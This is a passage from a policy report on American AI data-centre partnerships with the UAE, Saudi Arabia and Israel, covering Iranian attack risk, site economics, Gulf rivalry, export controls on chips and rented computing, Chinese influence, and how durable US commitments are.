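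*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) describes two options for air defence. Governments could put missiles, guns and perhaps lasers around the largest sites, or rely on the national systems that already protect cities and bases. Protecting a few points is usually cheaper than protecting a whole country. Soliman considers the task "eminently feasible", because Gulf defences had stopped about 93% of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95% of its drones by 6 May.

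Those rates are impressive for a country but less reassuring for a single building. If Iran aimed 20 drones at one campus and each drone had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be about 64%. Spreading the computing across several sites would limit the damage from a hit, but it would also mean more buildings to guard, more people to vet and, if each site ran the same model, more copies of the weights to protect.

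No government or company appears to have announced a dedicated air-defence system for data centres or agreed to pay for one. RUSI considers it an open question whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned sites, and what the owners would owe in return. The Gulf states will probably pay most of the cost, since they already finance many of the projects and run the national air defences. American companies would pay part of it if the hosts charged higher rents.

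Insurance is expensive too. Many commercial policies exclude war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of separate war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover. A payout can pay for a new building but can't recover lost data or stolen weights. Insurers could still help enforce a standard by refusing to cover sites that lack blast walls or a tested backup.

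### What the war does to the economics

Just Security reports that a data centre in the UAE is now likely to earn a lower return than one in the United States. The estimate comes from the Carnegie study, which shares two authors with the article. The study modelled a hypothetical 100 MW site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and calculated the present value of its profits over twelve years plus its value at the end.

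Before the war, getting such a site running took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. The earlier start was a large part of the UAE's advantage. The study then tested two scenarios for the war.

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | War insurance each year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
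| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital spending | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital spending | 7.8% lower |

The American site is worth about $10 billion, so the short war lowers the Emirati site's value by roughly $500 million. Most of that loss comes from delay. A full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, and the study estimates that a six-month delay in the United States would cost $353 million, or about 3.5% of the site's value. A similar loss would by itself erase the UAE's lead. Higher construction costs matter less because chips and other computing equipment account for 70 to 80% of capital spending. A 10% rise in the remaining costs therefore adds only 2 or 3% to the total. The insurance premium is small, but the owner pays it every year.

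The insurance assumption looks optimistic. At Soliman's figure of $30–50 billion for a gigawatt, 100 MW would cost about $4 billion, and a 0.5% premium would be $20 million a year. Insuring the whole site at the wartime price quoted above would cost $200 million, if that price was for a year's cover. The model also omits the cost of hardening.

More importantly, the study assumes that data centres earn the same revenue everywhere, but customers may pay less for a service that a missile could interrupt. By its figures, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If 5% less revenue lowers it by as much, a 5% discount for the risk of attack would reduce a site's value more than the study's entire short-war scenario.

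The study also omits factors that favour the UAE, whose government can subsidise a site or accept a low return for political reasons. The delay may also be shorter than the study's assumption, at least for the flagship project. G42 completed the first two buildings about 19 months after the two presidents unveiled the campus, although the buildings were not yet in service. Most projects will not get the same priority. The study's 22-month estimate also rests largely on this one campus, and its model does not cover Saudi Arabia or Israel.

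A separate comparison, GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, found similar total costs in the two countries but left out differences in the time needed to connect a large site to the grid. The two findings are compatible if the UAE's main attraction was speed, which the war threatens.

Any security requirement that delays an opening will meet resistance for the same reason. Based on the study's American figures, a three-month wait for an audit would cost about $178 million, far more than the audit itself. American officials would do better to set the requirements before construction starts and inspect the site as it is built.

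### Does the war bring the partners together?

The argument that the war strengthens cooperation is that Iran threatens the Gulf states, Israel and American companies at once, so they need one another more. Washington rewarded the UAE's wartime help with easier access to chips. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Soliman compares the Gulf with Taiwan, where the world's leading chip industry grew during decades of threats from China.

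The comparison with Taiwan is imperfect because customers stayed with Taiwanese factories when they could not get the same chips elsewhere, whereas Amazon urged its customers to move out of the Gulf within days. The war brought the American and Emirati governments closer and led to an export permission, but a shared standard would also require them to agree on protections.

The opposing argument is that American data centres are a liability.

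1. Iran attacks things that support or represent the United States.
2. American-run data centres do both.
3. A Gulf state that hosts them therefore suffers attacks it would otherwise avoid.
4. It will respond by hosting fewer of them and cooperating less.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. An Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The third step is only partly right, because Iran also struck airports and hotels in the UAE. A Gulf state without American data centres would still have been close to the war, and one with American bases would still have been a target. Hosting the data centres probably affected Iran's choice of targets more than its decision to attack.

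So far the Gulf governments have not behaved as the fourth step predicts. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia are still building, and Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July. But the war has undermined the hope, which Zalayat attributed to Gulf rulers, that American data centres would secure American protection. Just Security notes that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are instead dealing with the consequences of an American-led war.

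Foreign companies have more reason to hesitate than the governments do. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were going ahead almost as before while others were waiting. If American cloud companies stay away, the Gulf states will run more of the machines themselves, and the United States will lose the security of having an American operator on site. The war could therefore reduce American oversight even while it strengthens the alliance.

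### Saudi–Emirati rivalry

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have diplomatic relations and a common enemy in Iran, but they came into open conflict over Yemen shortly before the war. They had intervened there together against the Houthis in 2015. The UAE later backed the Southern Transitional Council, which wants an independent south, while Saudi Arabia backed the internationally recognised government. In December 2025 the council's forces seized most of Hadramawt, a province on the Saudi border, and neighbouring Mahra.

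On 30 December Saudi aircraft bombed the Yemeni port of Mukalla. Saudi Arabia said they had hit weapons and vehicles shipped from the UAE for the separatists, which the UAE denied. With Saudi support, the head of Yemen's government ordered Emirati forces to leave within 24 hours, and the UAE announced that it would withdraw them. Saudi-backed forces retook both provinces in January 2026. Saudi Arabia's war with the Houthis on its southern border has since escalated, and it is now fighting without the UAE, its original partner in the war.

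Saudi Arabia and the UAE also compete for the same business. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, a rule aimed largely at firms based in Dubai. In AI, the UAE has the larger single campus and easier access to chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity in the longer term and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September. Amazon has promised up to 50 MW of capacity in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026. Both companies also operate in the UAE, so they could place their next projects in either country.

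This competition could strengthen or weaken security. If audits take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a country could attract customers by requiring fewer. But customers with valuable model weights want protection, and G42 has already used its security regime as an argument for getting chips. The risk that countries will loosen requirements to compete is greatest with customers who care more about price than secrecy, such as those running openly released models. Washington could limit this risk by setting the same minimum for both countries on the same day, so that neither had to go first. Riyadh already has a reason to see any new condition as a further handicap, because Humain lacks the licence exemption that G42 has.

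Rivalry also makes it harder for Saudi Arabia and the UAE to share reports of break-ins. If a Saudi company admitted a serious breach, Emirati competitors might tell its customers. After Mukalla, Saudi officials also may not want Emirati inspectors to learn where a data centre keeps its backup power. The American centre proposed earlier for Israel and Saudi Arabia, which would remove the victim's name before passing on a warning, would be useful for Saudi Arabia and the UAE too.

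The rivalry probably rules out the most convenient backup, in which Riyadh and Abu Dhabi would each host a standby for the other. That arrangement would offer little protection against Iran anyway, because Iranian missiles can reach both. Mumbai, about 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf, may be a better choice for a service that has to respond quickly. Soliman estimates that a signal takes only 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from Gulf data centres to South Asian users and back. India and the UAE have signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they could negotiate the security terms for a standby in its working groups. Saudi Arabia would have to negotiate separately.

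## Chinese influence and the routes by which technology could reach China

American officials worry that China could benefit from American technology in the Gulf. They often call this "Chinese influence", a term that covers four separate claims. Smugglers may ship chips to China. Chinese companies may rent chips that stay in Gulf data centres. Spies or employees may steal model weights or know-how. The Chinese government may also use trade and investment to pressure a Gulf government into sharing technology. Missing chips would be evidence of smuggling, but not of renting or of stolen weights or know-how, and a large trade relationship is not evidence of any of the four.

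### Smuggled chips

Smugglers sell AI chips to China. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips illegally. A larger case, still unproven, involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

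No comparable case in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Israel appears to be public. The most serious allegation is against G42. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* cites reports from 2022 that G42 was passing advanced American semiconductors to China, some of which allegedly helped improve Chinese missiles. The US government has not published the evidence, and G42 has denied having ties to China's military. The reports predate G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, so they are weak evidence of how it handles chips now.

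The absence of known diversions through Saudi Arabia and Israel is not strong evidence that none have occurred either. Humain, the Saudi AI company, received its first large shipments only in 2026. Most Israeli buyers have not needed licences, so American officials have fewer records to check for diversion. Dubai is the most obvious transit point, and BIS has blacklisted many companies in the UAE for supplying American components to Iran and Russia.

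In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It did not name Israel, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The omission is mildly reassuring about Israel but less so about the two Gulf states, because BIS already required licences for most buyers there and had little reason to list those countries.

Smuggling is the easiest of the four problems to control. Janet Egan told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that inspections could manage it fairly well, perhaps with location-reporting technology on the chips. Nvidia's newest systems also come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne. The 35,000 chips that Humain may buy would fill about 490 such racks, which an inspector could count in a day or two. But BIS may not have enough inspectors. According to the American Security Project, it lost staff and $20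 million of its budget in 2025. The organization urged Congress to approve most of a requested increase from $171 million to $303 million.

### Chips sold to Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company can also try to buy chips openly through a subsidiary in another country. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. In January 2025 it moved part of the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Some exporters then wondered whether they could sell to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence.

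The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that they could not, wherever the subsidiary was. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the license requirement also covers computers containing the chips.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody has established how many chips reached Chinese companies abroad during the year of confusion. Israel was probably the only one of the three partners affected, because buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed a licence regardless of who owned them. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

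### Renting the same chips

Until November 2026, American law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore rent computing power to customers who would have needed a licence to buy the chips.

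The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard disks containing training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and it planned to bring the trained model's weights home while the chips stayed there. No similar operation in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Israel appears to be public, but until recently one could have been legal and nobody would have had to report it.

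Congress has tried to close this gap through legislation. A bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote. The House passed a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). It would let the Commerce Department require a licence when, for example, a Chinese company wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in another country (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS needed the law because its existing powers did not clearly cover rented computing. The institute also considered the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

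BIS acted before the Senate, with a rule of 19 November 2026 that requires a licence for chips that will serve large Chinese customers. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, the change of use can itself require a licence. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

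The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s equals roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A cluster of that size is small compared with those that train today's leading models, but still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on a version of the H100. A company renting 760 H100s could do the same amount of computing in about five months.

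A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of several providers. BIS counts linked data centres together, but unconnected providers may not know about one another. Chips in separate buildings are poorly suited to training one large model, though they would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

The rule is also more lenient than the one for sales. When a Chinese-owned company in Dubai applies to buy advanced chips, BIS presumes it will refuse, but it will consider applications to rent that company large numbers of the same chips case by case. The rule could also face a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about existing data centres contestable, and Wiley notes that BIS has narrowed its old opinions without fully overturning them. A law passed by Congress would be harder to challenge.

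### Did the limits disappear with the licences?

Just Security's criticism of the UAE rule included an argument about remote access:

1. The limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres were in the chip licences.
2. G42 no longer needs licences for new chips.
3. No other rule stops Chinese companies from renting those chips.
4. So they can now rent them freely.

The first premise is plausible, though the licences are confidential. The second is correct until at least April 2027. The third was nearly correct when Just Security published the argument, because the only other limit was the narrow rule on AI training. It has been wrong about large rentals since November, because the new rule is an end-use control, and BIS kept those controls when it exempted G42 from licensing.

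G42 must therefore turn away large Chinese customers or get a licence to serve them, but officials may find it harder to tell whether it complies. A licence could require G42 to report its customers and admit inspectors, while the new rule relies mainly on the data centre to investigate who owns its customers. Egan told The Cipher Brief that checks of this kind must be more than "on-paper" and are harder to supervise in another country. She pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made many for Huawei, which ordered them through a shell company.

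American operators reduce the risk of technology reaching China through the UAE. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Cipher Brief that American cloud companies would run about 80% of the computing capacity going there. Those companies screen their own customers. The Saudi company Humain does the screening in the data centres it runs, although the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still require further checks in the export licences it issues.

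By December 2026, American rules treated the main kinds of transaction as follows.

| Transaction | American rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in Dubai, Riyadh or Tel Aviv | Licence required, which BIS will normally refuse | The buyer may hide its owner |
| Renting more than about 760 H100s, or the equivalent, to a Chinese company | Licence required, with case-by-case review | The customer may use a front company |
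| Renting it a smaller number | Usually no licence, except for dangerous uses or users | The customer may combine several providers |
| Renting chips to a Chinese online shop for its recommendation system | Exempt from the new rule | The shop may use the chips for something else |
| Running a Chinese open model in a Gulf data centre | No general export-control ban | The operator may come to depend on the model |

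### Theft through people and equipment

American courts have convicted people of stealing AI know-how for China, but none of those thefts was from a data centre in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Israel. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. He did this as an employee in California, so stricter terms for the UAE would not have stopped him.

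The evidence about the UAE consists of warnings. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence officials feared G42 could become a channel for passing advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Their concern was based largely on G42's business ties, and officials have not published evidence that anyone copied a model's weights in the UAE. No theft of weights from a Saudi or Israeli site appears to be publicly known either.

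Israel has the clearest documented case of know-how reaching China, though it involved weapons rather than AI. In December 2021 Israeli prosecutors said they intended to charge ten people and three companies with illegally exporting missiles to China. The government had not authorized these exports, unlike the arms sales that caused Israel's earlier disputes with Washington. Researchers at the planned joint AI laboratories could likewise sell the knowledge they acquire.

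Many data centres in the UAE do not allow Chinese nationals to enter, according to Adamson, who visited one and found its security robust in many ways. This ban is easy to check but would not keep out a technician of another nationality recruited by Chinese intelligence. Logging who reads the model weights and requiring two people to approve any copy would apply to everyone, regardless of nationality.

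Chinese equipment is harder to keep out of data centres than Chinese visitors are. The centres use thousands of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables, and Chinese companies are among the largest makers. A bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 to bar Chinese-made transceivers from sensitive US government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). The bill responds to a risk and does not prove that anyone has used the devices for theft. It would not apply to commercial data centres in the Gulf.

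An operator could keep a promise to avoid Huawei and still have a lot of Chinese hardware in its data centre. Encryption would protect data passing through a compromised transceiver, but operators often leave traffic between chips unencrypted to save time. A useful standard would specify which components must come from approved suppliers and which links must be encrypted, instead of banning one company.

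China can also learn from American models in ways that physical security at Gulf data centres would not prevent. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on another model's answers or through casual conversations in Silicon Valley.

### Chinese companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

China is the largest trading partner of both Gulf states, as Egan told The Cipher Brief, which may give Beijing leverage over them. There appears to be no public case of a Gulf government changing a decision about American technology because China asked or threatened it, but there are several in which Washington got a Gulf government or company to give up something Chinese.

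The best example is G42, which used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the US and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The following month the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft bought a stake in the company two months later.

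The divestment applied to G42 but not to the whole Emirati state. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, reportedly took over management of G42's China fund. The main Emirati mobile operators have also used Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. American concern about Huawei was one obstacle in the UAE's negotiations to buy F-35 fighters, which the UAE suspended in December 2021. American intelligence agencies also reportedly believed that a building site at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, was a secret Chinese military facility. The UAE denied this but halted the work after American officials objected. In 2023 The Washington Post reported, from leaked documents, that American intelligence had seen signs of renewed construction.

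Saudi Arabia never cut ties with Chinese technology companies as broadly as G42 did. Huawei supplies part of the 5G network run by STC, the state-controlled telephone company, although Washington has pressed Riyadh about Huawei's role since 2019. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. STC also has a joint cloud company with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which began serving Saudi customers in 2022. Alat, a manufacturer owned by the Public Investment Fund, invested $2 billion in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, which agreed to build a factory in the kingdom.

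Aramco's Chinese ties matter more now that it owns 49% of Humain. In 2024 one of Aramco's venture funds reportedly invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that BIS blacklisted in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The investment does not give Zhipu access to Humain's chips, but Zhipu is the kind of customer that Humain must refuse, and American officials could reasonably ask whether anyone at Aramco deals with both companies.

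These ties are well documented, but none is evidence that chips or model weights reached China. The telephone network is the most direct connection, because Humain's traffic may pass through Huawei equipment. If customers encrypt their data, someone controlling that equipment could see when they were connected and how much they sent, but could not read the data or copy a model's weights.

### Chinese models on American chips

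Gulf developers can use Chinese AI without buying any Chinese hardware. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model developed with G42. The model was based on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and ran on hardware from the American company Cerebras. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco's digital subsidiary announced in February 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its Dammam data centre.

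Downloading an open model from Alibaba does not send American technology to China, because the developer can run it on machines with no connection to the company. The model might still contain hidden flaws or give answers that reflect Chinese censorship. A ministry that has adapted it to its own records may also find it expensive to switch to another model.

K2 Think therefore gives American officials little reason to withhold chips from the UAE, though it weakens the claim that American chips will keep Chinese AI out of the Gulf. The university based the next version of K2 Think, released in January 2026, on its own model. A country can thus start with a Chinese model and replace it later, at least while few services depend on it.

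### Chinese companies in Israeli infrastructure

The best-known Chinese company in Israeli infrastructure is Shanghai International Port Group, which has operated a new container terminal in Haifa since 2021 under a 25-year agreement. American warships visit Haifa, and American officials feared the company could observe the ships or collect electronic signals. Israel reportedly declined an American offer to inspect the port's security. There is no public proof of spying at the port. Chinese companies also dug tunnels for Tel Aviv's light rail and helped build a new port at Ashdod.

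The terminal could help China watch ships, but it would be of little use for stealing AI, because a model's weights do not pass through it and Israeli data centres can receive chips by air. The disagreement over inspection matters more, because if Israel would not let Americans inspect a port that a Chinese company operates, it may also object to American inspectors in Israeli data centres.

Israel has since become more cautious about Chinese investment. It created a committee in 2019 to review foreign investments for security risks. In May 2020 it chose an Israeli company over a Hong Kong group to build the large Sorek 2 desalination plant, less than two weeks after the American secretary of state raised concerns about Chinese investment on a visit. Israeli mobile operators have not used Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. In late 2025 the army began withdrawing Chinese-made cars from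 its officers because it feared the cars' cameras and sensors could collect information.

China may also have pressured Israel. In December 2023 Israeli importers complained that Chinese suppliers were delaying electronic components by demanding extra paperwork, and the following month the Chinese state shipping company COSCO stopped serving Israeli ports. Both happened during the war in Gaza, while the Houthis were attacking ships, so COSCO may have stopped because of the danger. Neither case involved a demand for American technology.

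### Selling chips to China directly

In January 2026 the United States began to consider allowing sales of some advanced chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. President Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

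Nvidia may be allowed to sell H200s to China, so an Emirati official could reasonably ask why G42 should keep them from reaching China. The question is hard to answer fully. A smuggled H200 would escape the fee, the check for military users and the cap on total sales to China, set at half of American sales, but it would not give China a kind of chip it cannot obtain legally.

The new BIS policy does not cover newer chips such as the B200. It sets an upper limit of 21,000 on the bureau's scale of processing performance. The H200 scores about 16,000 and the B200 about 36,000, and the GB300s that G42 and Humain may buy are faster still. China therefore has as much reason as before to obtain these newer chips through the Gulf. The policy also does not make it safer to expose the weights of an American model, whichever chips the model runs on.

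The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports of the chips to China from other countries, so a licence for Nvidia would not let G42 sell its old H200s there. The same presumption applies to a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary, even for a chip that its parent in Shanghai might get. The difference makes some sense because officials can impose the fee and testing on shipments from the United States, but it will look strange to a Gulf government that Washington has asked to treat Chinese buyers as a danger.

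The January rule also sets security conditions. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The application must describe the site's physical security and list any remote users from China and several other countries, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS has published no equivalent list for the more powerful chips going to G42. It could adapt the January conditions for the Gulf.

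### Would refusing the Gulf hand it to Huawei?

The usual argument against restricting the Gulf states is as follows:

1. They will build large AI data centres whether or not Washington helps.
2. If Washington refuses them chips, Huawei will supply them.
3. A Gulf that runs on Chinese technology would be worse for the United States than one that runs on American technology with some risk of leaks.
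4. So Washington should supply the chips.

The first premise is plausible because the Gulf states have money, land and power, and kept building during the war with Iran. The second premise depends on how many chips Huawei can spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them in China. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026.

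By published specifications, one Nvidia B200 roughly matches three Huawei 910Cs. Replacing the 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement would therefore take about 1.5 million 910Cs, two and a half times Huawei's planned output for 2026. Replacing even the first 70,000 chips, 35,000 each for G42 and Humain, would take more than a third of that output, and Chinese companies want the same chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the UAE and Saudi Arabia only a few thousand chips of an older model and had not completed a sale.

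Any Gulf buyer of Huawei's chips also faces a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, with penalties that include losing export privileges, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A company that used them in one data center could lose its supply of Nvidia chips for the others.

Huawei could not have replaced American suppliers in 2025 or 2026, though it could have supplied some smaller projects. Its output is growing, and if the United States refused to allow chip exports to the Gulf for several years, buyers there would have a reason to help Huawei expand. Huawei does not have to match Nvidia to gain influence, because it can sell cloud services, network equipment and systems that run open models on fewer chips.

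The third premise is harder to test. The American Security Project warns that Chinese systems in Gulf infrastructure would let Beijing conduct surveillance in the region. It also argues that broad export controls have already ceded influence over the region's AI to China. G42's history is evidence against that argument, because the company dropped Huawei to get American chips while American controls were tightening.

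The argument is a good reason to sell chips to the Gulf, but it does little to justify waiving security conditions. Even Egan, who wants American technology to "crowd out" China's, recommends safeguards. A Gulf buyer would leave over an American condition only if complying were worse for it than switching to a supplier with fewer and slower chips. Encrypting weights or admitting an auditor is very unlikely to be that burdensome. Washington can therefore ask for more now than it may be able to when Huawei has chips to spare.

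### Will the Gulf states hedge whatever they sign?

Sceptics about any agreement make a different argument:

1. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on both the United States and China.
2. Governments in that position keep ties with both, whatever they promise either.
3. Those ties give China a way to obtain American technology.
4. So security agreements with them will not hold.

The first two premises fit the record well. Both countries gave up some Chinese ties to get American technology and kept many others.

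| | Gave up or promised to avoid | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42's Huawei equipment and Chinese investments; work on the Khalifa Port site, at least for a time | Huawei in mobile networks; Chinese investments under another Abu Dhabi company; the use of Chinese open models |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei equipment at Humain; any connection between licensed chips and Huawei systems | Huawei in STC's network; Huawei and Alibaba cloud services; the partnership with Lenovo |

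Saudi and Emirati ties to China become a security problem when they involve the same staff, equipment or customers as a protected data centre. A Huawei mast in Jeddah does not give anyone access to Humain's servers, and Abu Dhabi's shares in a Chinese company do not give that company the means to decrypt an American model. An auditor can check each building for shared staff, equipment and customers.

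As far as the public record shows, the two governments did not ignore their promises. They made narrow promises and kept the Chinese ties that those promises did not cover. G42 gave up the most and had the most to gain, because Washington was considering whether to blacklist it and Microsoft was considering whether to invest in it. The UAE would not accept American terms on the F-35, which shows that it will refuse terms it considers too demanding.

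American negotiators should expect the Gulf states to keep trading with China, and should not use leverage on demanding that they stop. It would be more useful to specify which Chinese equipment, owners, staff and customers a protected data centre may not have, and to require the operator to report any change. The promise to avoid Huawei covers only part of that list, and does not cover Alibaba, Zhipu or a little-known front company in Dubai.

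## How far partners can rely on American commitments

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be paying for security measures for many years, so they have reason to ask how long American commitments will last. Most of what the United States has offered them and Israel would not survive a change of officials, party or political mood in Washington.

One large American commitment to the UAE has already fallen through. On 20 January 2021, the last day of Trump's first term, the UAE signed an agreement to buy fifty F-35 fighters. The Biden administration paused the sale for review a week later, then asked for further conditions, and the UAE suspended the talks that December.

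### From a statute to an unpublished understanding

How easily Washington can undo a commitment depends mainly on who has to agree. The table starts with the hardest to undo.

| Instrument | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | None guarantees chips to any of the three partners | A new law |
| Regulation | The UAE's place in Country Group A:5 | A new BIS rule, without public comment |
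| Enforcement policy | Israel's access to chips from May 2025 to November 2026 | A BIS announcement |
| Licence | Humain's 35,000 chips | A BIS decision, without notice |
| Political declaration | The US–Israel joint statement | Officials stop acting on it |
| Unpublished understanding | The US–Saudi AI memorandum | The same, and outsiders may never know |

BIS could demote the UAE as abruptly as it promoted it. But the UAE rule is public, and Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies it benefits would lobby to keep it, a protection that a private understanding lacks.

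The agreement between Microsoft and G42 doesn't fit the ranking, because it is a contract between two companies. An election has no effect on it, and Microsoft can enforce it in London. However, it does not oblige BIS to approve any chip exports.

The Saudi nuclear agreement has gone through a more formal process than any of the chip deals. *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August 2026, which opened a 90-day review, and that House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it. An agreement that survives such a review is harder for opponents to attack later, but the review does not protect it from the president, who had already added the condition that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel.

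American restrictions have lasted longer than American permissions. The licence requirement for chips going to the Gulf dates from 2023 and still applies to Saudi Arabia after a change of party in the White House. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to reduce licence applications for approved data centres, but it lasted only four months.

### Agency disputes and investment pledges

American officials have disagreed about what they had promised, even under the same president. In 2025 G42 sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years, but each got permission for only 35,000, Just Security reports. The Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges first. The State Department hinted at concerns about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence agencies' warnings about Emirati ties to China. The Wall Street Journal reported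 in October 2025 that the delay had frustrated Nvidia and some senior administration officials.

At a Washington conference in May 2026, Georgia Adamson said the slow approvals showed "a certain level of hesitancy" in Congress and the administration (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*). Mohammed Soliman thought the larger problem was unclear American policy. The two explanations can both be true, but a partner can plan around a clear refusal or list of conditions much more easily than around an argument between departments.

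Investment pledges are a particularly poor condition for a lasting arrangement because a partner may need years to show that it has met them. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and for most of that time any official who wants to delay a shipment can argue that it has not yet invested enough. By contrast, an auditor can confirm that a data centre encrypts its model weights, and the operator then knows that it has met Washington's requirement.

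### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The most damaging doubt about American commitments concerns the Trump family's business. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump returned to office, two associates of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Both also held top positions at G42 (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49%*). The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, paid $250 million upfront, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities, and gained two board seats (EnterpriseAM, *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*). World Liberty's founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

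Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus four months after the contract, and the Commerce Department approved G42's first chips ten months after it. The public did not learn of the purchase until The Wall Street Journal reported it, about a year after it was made. The licence exemption followed in July 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement "corruption, plain and simple" and wanted Witkoff and other officials to testify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reports that in June, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after investing. After the July rule, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", according to The Jerusalem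 Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

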